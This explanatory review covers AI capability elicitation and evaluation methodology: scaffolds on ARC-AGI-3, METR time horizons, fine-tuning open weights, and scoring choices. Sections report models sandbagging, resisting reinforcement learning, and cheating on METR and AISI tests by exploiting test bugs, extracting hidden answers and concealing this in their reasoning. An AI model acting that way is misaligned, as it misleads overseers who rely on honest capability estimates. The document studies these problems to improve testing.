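ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds and published the results together in September 2026. The score rewards a player for completing levels in few moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score and a cost for each reasoning setting (costs here are to the nearest thousand dollars):

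| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

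The Standard harness keeps a text record of the game and the model's visible replies. It prompts the model to write notes, but it discards private reasoning and deletes the oldest turns when the record gets too long. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. It sends the private reasoning back to the model with each request and replaces old turns with a summary.

The reasoning setting made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model did its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

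To find out which differences mattered, Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games, where the two harnesses gave scores 63 points apart. Summarising old turns instead of deleting them closed 43% of the gap. Also keeping the invitation to take notes raised this to 86%. Summaries plus private reasoning closed the whole gap without the invitation. Each version played each game only once, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that good notes can replace much of the lost reasoning.

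ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide what to write down. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter instead measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize's testing policy is to report the two kinds of result separately.

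TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7%. On the public games, OpenAI raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping its reasoning and summarising old turns. OpenAI ran that test itself and benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's results for Astra also suggest that changing the harness can raise scores.

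The same interface can still disadvantage some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a scaffold that discards it may hurt them more than models trained differently. OpenAI also uses both features in ChatGPT and Codex. The 99.9% figure is therefore a better guide to what people could do with Astra on such games, while the 62.7% figure is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

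### Scaffolds built for particular tasks

A scaffold can also contain knowledge that people worked out in advance. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-crafted scaffold, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The benchmark's official leaderboard excludes scaffolds made for its games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, sets up a separate community leaderboard for them.

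Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 achieved that score with Strands Agents' own open-source scaffold, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The claim is unverified. Even if it is correct, it wouldn't show how much the scaffold would help on other tasks.

Testers should exclude specialised scaffolds when measuring how well a model handles unfamiliar problems, but allow for them when estimating what an attacker could do, because an attacker may spend months preparing for one target.

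The model may also be able to build the scaffold. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, play five development games with them, and revise the code twice. Across 27 attempts, scores ranged from zero to nearly the maximum. Even when a scaffold did well, later revisions did not reliably carry over to new games or preserve what already worked. A tester who has a model build only one scaffold could therefore get almost any score, so testers would need to try several.

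### When the scaffold changes the question

Scaffolds also affect tests of how a model tends to behave. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026; first released in March, revised in October) tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered questions directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers in total.

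Averaged over all models and benchmarks, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as negligible. A map-reduce scaffold lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. This scaffold splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies.

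The map-reduce scaffold also changed the questions, usually leaving out the multiple-choice options when it split them up, so most copies of the model answered an open question. Gringras tested this change separately by asking five models the same questions with and without options. Without options, the share of safe answers was 4.8 points higher on bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 9.2 points lower. Some of these differences may come from the grading, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones.

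Removing the options raised the safety scores on those two benchmarks, but map-reduce lowered the overall average, so the format alone can't explain the drop. The drop may also come from the last step, in which the model has to turn several open replies into one of the original options.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4. A developer that tests only the bare model could therefore overestimate or underestimate how safe it will be in a product. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the testing software, and Gringras calls for an independent replication, although the main map-reduce result holds without Opus. The study covers short questions, so it doesn't show how scaffolds affect the safety of agents on long tasks.

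### METR's earlier and smaller gains

In its 2024 study, METR found that scaffolds mattered much less than the developer's post-training, the further training that follows pre-training. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, with about 60% of the weight on question answering and reasoning and most of the rest on coding and computer systems. With one basic scaffold, success rose from about 5% for the original pre-trained model to about 30% for the version OpenAI released in June 2023, which METR reports as a 26-point gain from post-training.

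METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the agent around it. It rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the true improvement could be zero or well above 8 percentage points.

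METR's basic scaffold already worked well enough for these tasks, which may be why the additions helped so little. Two public agents, AutoGPT and the one based on LangChain, did noticeably worse with the same model. METR concluded that it is easy to lower performance by accident. A poor scaffold can lower performance a great deal, even though refining a sound one may add little. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this pattern, since most of the improvement came from no longer discarding what the model had learned.

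METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained model, so the 26 points may exaggerate the effect of OpenAI's training. The 8 points may understate what testers could achieve, because METR had not tried many obvious techniques.

### Whether modern training leaves a large gap

Developers have since expanded their use of reinforcement learning, and some researchers argue that this training now does most of the elicitation that testers used to attempt with prompts and scaffolds. Developers have full access to the model and strong commercial reasons to improve it, so they will probably find most of the ability that is easy to reach. This argument applies mainly to tasks like those in training, at similar token budgets. METR's study supports it, because OpenAI's training achieved far more than METR's scaffolds. Starace's finding that Opus's results differed little between two scaffolds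 with the same tools also supports it.

Proponents accept that models may underperform on messier tasks, where success is hard to check and therefore hard to reward. As a precaution, they suggest assuming that, with better elicitation, a model could do as well on these tasks as it does on the tasks it trained on. For example, if a model can complete coding projects that take a person ten hours, a tester would assume that it could also complete ten-hour projects in running a business.

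One reply is that developers put much more work into training models for coding, which earns them a lot of money, than for operating a graphical interface or running a shop. Many of the mistakes models make in these less-trained jobs may come from poor elicitation. The proposed assumption allows for this, but it requires a way to match the difficulty of very different tasks, and it could still underestimate a model that is better at something dangerous than at coding.

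Critics also argue that in three years people will know much more about getting results from today's models, so the fact that nobody can name a missing technique now is weak evidence that none exists. The success of reasoning models showed that earlier training had left a good deal of ability unused. *ARC-AGI-3* cites o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as an example of an idea that began in outside research on scaffolds and was later built into a model. The paper predicts that other general ideas will follow. Critics add that current methods may gradually stop working on more advanced systems, and that testers might not notice.

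The ARC-AGI-3 results complicate both positions. Reinforcement learning may reduce what a clever scaffold can add, but it can also make a model dependent on particular ways of working, such as having its earlier reasoning available. A tester whose scaffold works differently may miss much of the capability gained in training. This is a particular risk for outside testers who use one neutral scaffold for every company's models.

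The dispute is hardest to settle for dangerous abilities that developers have little commercial reason to train. Moderate elicitation might make a model much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon, which would matter most for models with public weights. METR acknowledged in 2024 that there might be more room for easy improvement in dangerous abilities than on the tasks it had used. None of these scaffold experiments measured help with biological weapons.

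## Experiments with retraining and with deliberately hidden abilities

Comparing two scaffolds shows which one gets more out of a model, but not how much the better one still misses. Measuring that gap requires knowing the model's full ability, which nobody knows. Some researchers get around this by making a model whose hidden ability they can measure. They take a model that can do a task and train it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a password. They then test which elicitation methods can raise the model's score without the password to its score with the password.

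Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* because researchers knew of only a few natural cases of failed elicitation. They used small open models, which imitated a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

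Fine-tuning worked well when the team had good examples to train on. On tasks with long answers, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the team trained on a weak model's answers, the results often stayed well below the target, however many answers it used. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this problem weakened Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

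Testers who have no good examples of a dangerous skill can try reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade the model's own attempts. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because it then produced few correct solutions to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning, and the models withstood it on biosecurity and AI research tasks.

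### Prompting and steering compared with fine-tuning

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared fine-tuning with two lighter methods, prompting and steering. Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Some of the models they tested had an ordinary password lock, and others had a lock designed to be harder to undo.

Prompting was enough to recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, where answers are short, but on a coding task only fine-tuning recovered it from the models with the more robust lock. In the 2024 study, by contrast, fine-tuning needed the fewest examples on tasks with long answers. A tester who checks a prompting method only on multiple-choice questions could therefore trust it too much.

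### A blind test

In these studies the researchers knew which models had a lock. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder by hiding this from the testers. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and the other had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To confuse the second team, the first also gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

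The testers first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, and the only model they said they would deploy was sandbagging. Prompting misled them because honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes in response to text unrelated to the task. The probes flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to the quirks, and the team did not trust them.

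In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the testers could also fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct example of a test revealed that the model they had wanted to deploy was sandbagging. They still got only two of the five right, partly because they ran out of time to train the other sandbagging model on the computer-security tasks where it was underperforming. When the researchers trained it on those tasks after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

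That was much more than the 13 points gained with the password, so fine-tuning had done more than undo the lock. It also raised some honest models' scores. The clearest case was noughts and crosses, where training took most models to nearly 100%. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in its one training example.

A gain from fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. The cause of the gain often doesn't matter for estimating capability, since an attacker who fine-tunes the model gets the higher performance either way. The exception is a gain that comes from memorising something that won't help outside the test.

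The choice of training task also mattered. One of the two models underperformed on many tasks, and training it on one of them usually helped on the others. The other model underperformed only on computer security, and training it on different tasks did not reveal this. Greenblatt and colleagues had likewise found that training on one locked subject often unlocked others, but training on one that had never been locked did little. This supports Redwood Research's warning that a model could underperform on just one dangerous task. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the same kind of task as the test.

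### How closely a planted lock resembles the real problem

A real hidden ability might depend on context in much more complicated ways than a password lock, which is a simple rule. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained most of their models to be good at the task before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to recover. In a toy experiment of theirs, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it later. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that fine-tuning may work better on password-locked models than on a model that sandbags because of its own goals.

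For prompting, the bias may be in the opposite direction. The team that built the models in the auditing game tried to make them resist prompts, unlike an ordinary model that just needs clearer instructions. Prompting's failure in that game is therefore weak evidence of how well it works on models that nobody has tampered with.

Many elicitation gaps also have nothing to do with hiding. A password is part of a prompt, so these experiments cover only abilities that the right prompt could bring out. They don't help estimate how much a model would gain from better tools or a larger token budget.

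The evidence that models can sandbag is stronger than the evidence that they do so unasked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for a particular accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also more prone to underperform in this way. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence of models scheming for strategic reasons, but in scenarios that researchers had constructed. They think today's models would probably not evade basic monitoring, partly because a model that plans to underperform may reveal this in its written reasoning. Their own locked models lacked that clue because they didn't need to reason about underperforming.

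Psychologists use multiple-choice questions to test whether people are faking poor memory or ability. Someone guessing among four options will get about 25% right, so a person who scores far below that must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) examined small language models that had been told to underperform. They tended to pick particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so a below-chance score would be an unreliable sign of sandbagging in such models.

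### OpenAI's worst-case test

An attacker who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to add skills as well as to recover hidden ones. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how capable such an attacker could make them. They describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

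The assumed attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This attacker can do a lot of extra training but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI took the attacker's role, using the training system it uses for its own reasoning models. It made a version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that almost never refused, and then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

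On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and the use of a web browser, leaving a smaller part to new biological skill.

Cybersecurity performance improved little or not at all. The original model had never refused these tests, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither further fine-tuning on worked examples nor a scaffold that chose among several possible actions added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts helped more, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. They note that this might be feasible for a well-resourced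 attacker working in private, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had rated below its High threshold, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

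OpenAI fine-tuned only its own models because, Wallace and colleagues say, it lacked the capacity to fine-tune the other open models. This uneven comparison would tend to make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that the release added little. But that conclusion depended on timing. OpenAI started with DeepSeek as its main comparison, and the Kimi and Qwen models, which came closer to the fine-tuned gpt-oss, appeared while the work was under way. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any one looking like a big step.

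### What the outside reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols, introduced a new test of that skill, and reported refusals separately from other failures. It rejected an urgent recommendation about elicitation, in which a reviewer asked it to run every test with a scaffold that picks the best of several attempts. OpenAI replied that it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain.

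METR (2025) was most dissatisfied with the criteria for the verdict. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for High capability in biology in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were. This mattered because o3, the model OpenAI used for comparison, was close to the threshold. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell short on ProtocolQA, so without published criteria readers can't tell how much the verdict depended on that test.

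The review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also wasn't asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a legitimate company that might retrain the model for biology and publish the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says it removed one reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

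### Why testers often leave fine-tuning out

Fine-tuning takes more resources than changing a prompt because it requires specialised data and training runs as well as testing. It also takes time, and the testers in the auditing game ran out of time even though they needed only one example per task. Outside testers may also lack the access they need to fine-tune a model.

Leaving retraining out of an evaluation can be reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, since most attackers can't freely retrain it either. Once someone has the weights, through publication or theft, they can retrain the model, and the developer can't monitor what they do with it. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, so the main concern is a small number of highly motivated people. Scores from the model before retraining are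 a poor guide to what those people could achieve, as the zero on OpenAI's biological-threat questions shows.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing with fine-tuning a necessary step before a developer publishes weights. Testers still have to choose a training budget, and too small a budget can mislead them, as a low token cap can, because an attacker may train for longer after the release. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that a model's resistance at one training budget was no evidence of resistance at a larger one.

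Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker's money, time, technical skill and knowledge of the subject before they start testing. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss, so readers can see which attackers its conclusion doesn't cover. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. OpenAI's result is also specific to a model from 2025. By December of that year, according to Zhang, an open-weight DeepSeek model was scoring higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks, so the finding that a fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below High is weak evidence of what attackers could do with newer open models.

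## The same test runs scored and analysed in different ways

In the experiments described so far, researchers reran a model each time they changed its budget, scaffold or training. An estimate can also change after testing. If two analysts get different figures from the same runs, the difference must come from how they scored the runs or which statistical methods they used.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

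In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a test result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

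METR normally counts such runs as failures. This time it also tried the alternatives:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The first interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the scoring rule, and both of the other estimates lie outside it, though it looks more useful than the second.

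The rule also determines how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

None of these rules shows how often Sol would have solved the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks legitimately, when it may only have found a quicker way. Counting it as success assumes that Sol could always have solved them. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, leaving those runs out makes it look better than it is. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which affect the estimate more than most tasks do.

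### How a few long tasks move the estimate

To estimate a time horizon, METR first needs to know how long each task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it usually pays people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then tries each task several times, and each run passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

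p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from 1 hour to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely, with less weight given to each task from a large family of similar ones. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

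Suppose that a suite has 20 tasks that take an hour and 5 that take 16 hours, all with equal weight, and a model tries each task once. It completes 16 of the short tasks (80%) and honestly completes 1 of the long ones (20%). It also gets a passing result on two other long tasks by cheating. With only two task lengths, the best curve goes exactly through both success rates, so the horizon is easy to calculate:

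| Treatment of the two runs with cheating | Success on 16-hour tasks | β | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 1 of 5 | 1.00 | 4 hours |
| Leave them out | 1 of 3 | 0.75 | 6.3 hours |
| Count them as successes | 3 of 5 | 0.35 | 50 hours |

Changing two results out of 25 raises the 50% horizon from 4 hours to 50 hours, although the longest task in the suite takes only 16 hours. With three successes on the long tasks, the curve falls only from 80% at 1 hour to 60% at 16 hours, so it doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. The 80% horizon is 1 hour in all three versions because each curve goes through the same point for the short tasks.

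If the model had cheated in all five long runs and the analyst had left them out, only the hour-long tasks would remain. Any falling curve that gives 80% at one hour fits those results equally well, so the 50% horizon could be anything above an hour. METR had a milder version of this problem when it left out Sol's runs, which helps explain why the interval became so wide.

METR's real suite is much larger, but it also has few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 228 tasks, of which 31 take at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, so neither 71 nor 270 hours can be treated as a precise measurement. Estimates for earlier models also relied on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that leading models in 2025 had horizons between 1 and 4 hours, where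 METR's data had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could improve its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to.

METR does not consider any of the three Sol figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable evidence for a model that follows the trend, but the trend can't help identify one that departs from it.

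### When the scoring rule mattered less

Seven months earlier, METR had faced the same choice with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An AI monitor checked 385 runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating, and people who read those runs confirmed 14. METR also found seven tasks with flaws, such as ambiguous instructions or a need for tools that the agent lacked. Combining the two choices gives four estimates of the 50% horizon:

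| | All tasks | Without the seven flawed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | about 2 h 45 min | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success | about 3 h 48 min | about 5 h 15 min |

METR looked for flawed tasks only among failed runs, so removing those tasks was likely to raise the estimate, and METR calls the procedure highly biased. But removing them raised the older GPT-5's horizon by about 28% too, so the comparison between the two models barely changed. Cheating is less likely to affect two models equally, because some models cheat much more than others.

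The largest of the four estimates is nearly twice the smallest, but METR reached the same conclusion for all of them. It thought that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the model to automate AI research or to survive on its own against people trying to shut it down. For Sol, the choice of rule could move the estimate from below 20 hours to far above it.

METR also used finished runs to estimate the longest horizon its suite could measure at the time. It gave an imaginary agent the best score that any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the flawed tasks. METR warns that the result is biased upwards, because METR picked the luckiest agent for each task after seeing the results, and some of those results may involve cheating.

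### METR's review of its statistical assumptions

Analysts can agree on every pass and fail but still disagree about which curve to fit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) tests many of these choices on existing runs. Earlier that month, METR had corrected its fitting method, which had included a penalty on β² that made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks in the suite, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

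METR then looked at reasonable alternatives to its corrected method, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes treated as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
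| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes oddly lowers its 50% horizon. This happens because the fitting method scores a curve by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each result. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a very easy task and the model fails, the curve loses ln 1,000, or about 6.9 points, which is ten times what it loses for a failure on a task where it predicted 50%. A few careless failures on easy tasks therefore make the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR replaced those failures with successes, Opus's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

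Other curves are less sensitive to easy tasks. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives METR tried gave 50% horizons up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to 100% higher. METR also compared how well the curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, and it puts Opus at a little over 8 hours. METR's standard method, which gives each model its own slope, did about as well as most of the others.

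Restricting the analysis to private tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from excluding RE-Bench, whose five tasks in the suite are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of runs, compared with 0–50% for Opus 4.5. The newer model may have seen the tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at this kind of optimisation problem, and that the drop illustrates how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

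The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest time estimates are probably too high on average, for the same reason that the top scorers on a noisy exam tend to do worse when they retake it. Limiting every task to eight hours lowers recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

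For a fuller correction, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much this raised the horizon, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. This produced the figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus. Three other curves gave similar results after the same adjustment, from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. The agreement is encouraging, but all four results depend on the extrapolation. METR says it can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

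Most of these choices lower recent estimates, but the results generally stay within METR's published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR calculates those intervals by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. It considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. In METR (2026), an earlier post on the limitations of time horizons, one of the method's main developers wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

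A correction of this size still matters to anyone using horizons to predict when AI will reach a given capability. If horizons double every four months, lowering an estimate by 36% pushes the predicted date back by about two and a half months. That is a small change for a forecast covering several years, but a large one for a company deciding whether its next model needs stronger safeguards.

### Cheating in cyber tests

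Theorists usually treat a test score as a lower bound on capability, which assumes that the successes are genuine. In July 2026 AISI examined how often models tried to get around the rules of its capture-the-flag cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it both falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and is taken to reach the goal by an unintended route. Examples include searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that isn't the target, and probing the testing software for the answer.

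AISI tested five models, with 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. None of the prompts encouraged cheating, but all five models attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
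| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly three points, so the order of models with similar rates may be due to chance. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often, and AISI thinks a model's training has a large effect. Sol stood out less here than in METR's tests. The two organisations used different tasks and definitions, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

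These are counts of attempts, many of which may have failed, so they don't measure how much cheating inflated AISI's scores. GPT-5.4's rate corresponds to 67 runs. If all of them had succeeded by cheating and would otherwise have failed, an unchecked score would have been 14 points too high. AISI says that it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated the results. The study is therefore evidence that cheating could inflate scores when testers don't check for it.

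Cheating is hard to detect, and AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models was unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. METR's monitor for Codex-Max had caught 95% of known examples from other models, but about half the runs it flagged turned out to be legitimate. Relying on such a monitor without human review could make a model look either better or worse than it was.

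Even a confirmed case of cheating can be hard to score in a cyber test. A model that breaks into the wrong machine has not solved the task, but it has shown a skill that an attacker might want. Counting the run as a failure is right if the score is meant to measure the intended skill, but it can understate how useful the model would be to a criminal, who has no reason to follow the tester's rules.

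### Averages and best attempts

In spring 2025 Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on five RE-Bench tasks, in which a model tries to improve a piece of AI research code. A score of 1 matches a good human-written solution. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says the company first published a score of about 0.15, then changed it to about 0.72 by giving the model credit for several attempts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, gives the new score as 0.73 and says the company recalculated it "using METR's methodology".

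The same attempts by the same model can produce different scores, depending on how they are combined. Suppose eight attempts at a task score 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Their average is 0.15, but the best scores 0.7. Counting only the best attempt is realistic on RE-Bench because a program can measure how well each solution works.

Google's conclusion stayed the same after the score rose almost fivefold. In the updated card, Google still reports that Gemini achieves roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average and has not reached either of the company's capability thresholds for AI research. It rules out one threshold because of the model's "poor median performance". The card isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a model can have a poor median score and a high best score. But someone trying to automate research could keep the best of several solutions, and Google did not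 explain why it judged that risk by the median.

Google described its results differently again in a later technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, saying that the best agent solutions scored between 50% and 125% as much as the best expert-written ones. It again concluded that the model had not reached the thresholds. The report covers later versions of Gemini, so the change may partly reflect new runs. In its cyber tests, Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 50 attempts succeeded, depending on the set of challenges. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 40% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

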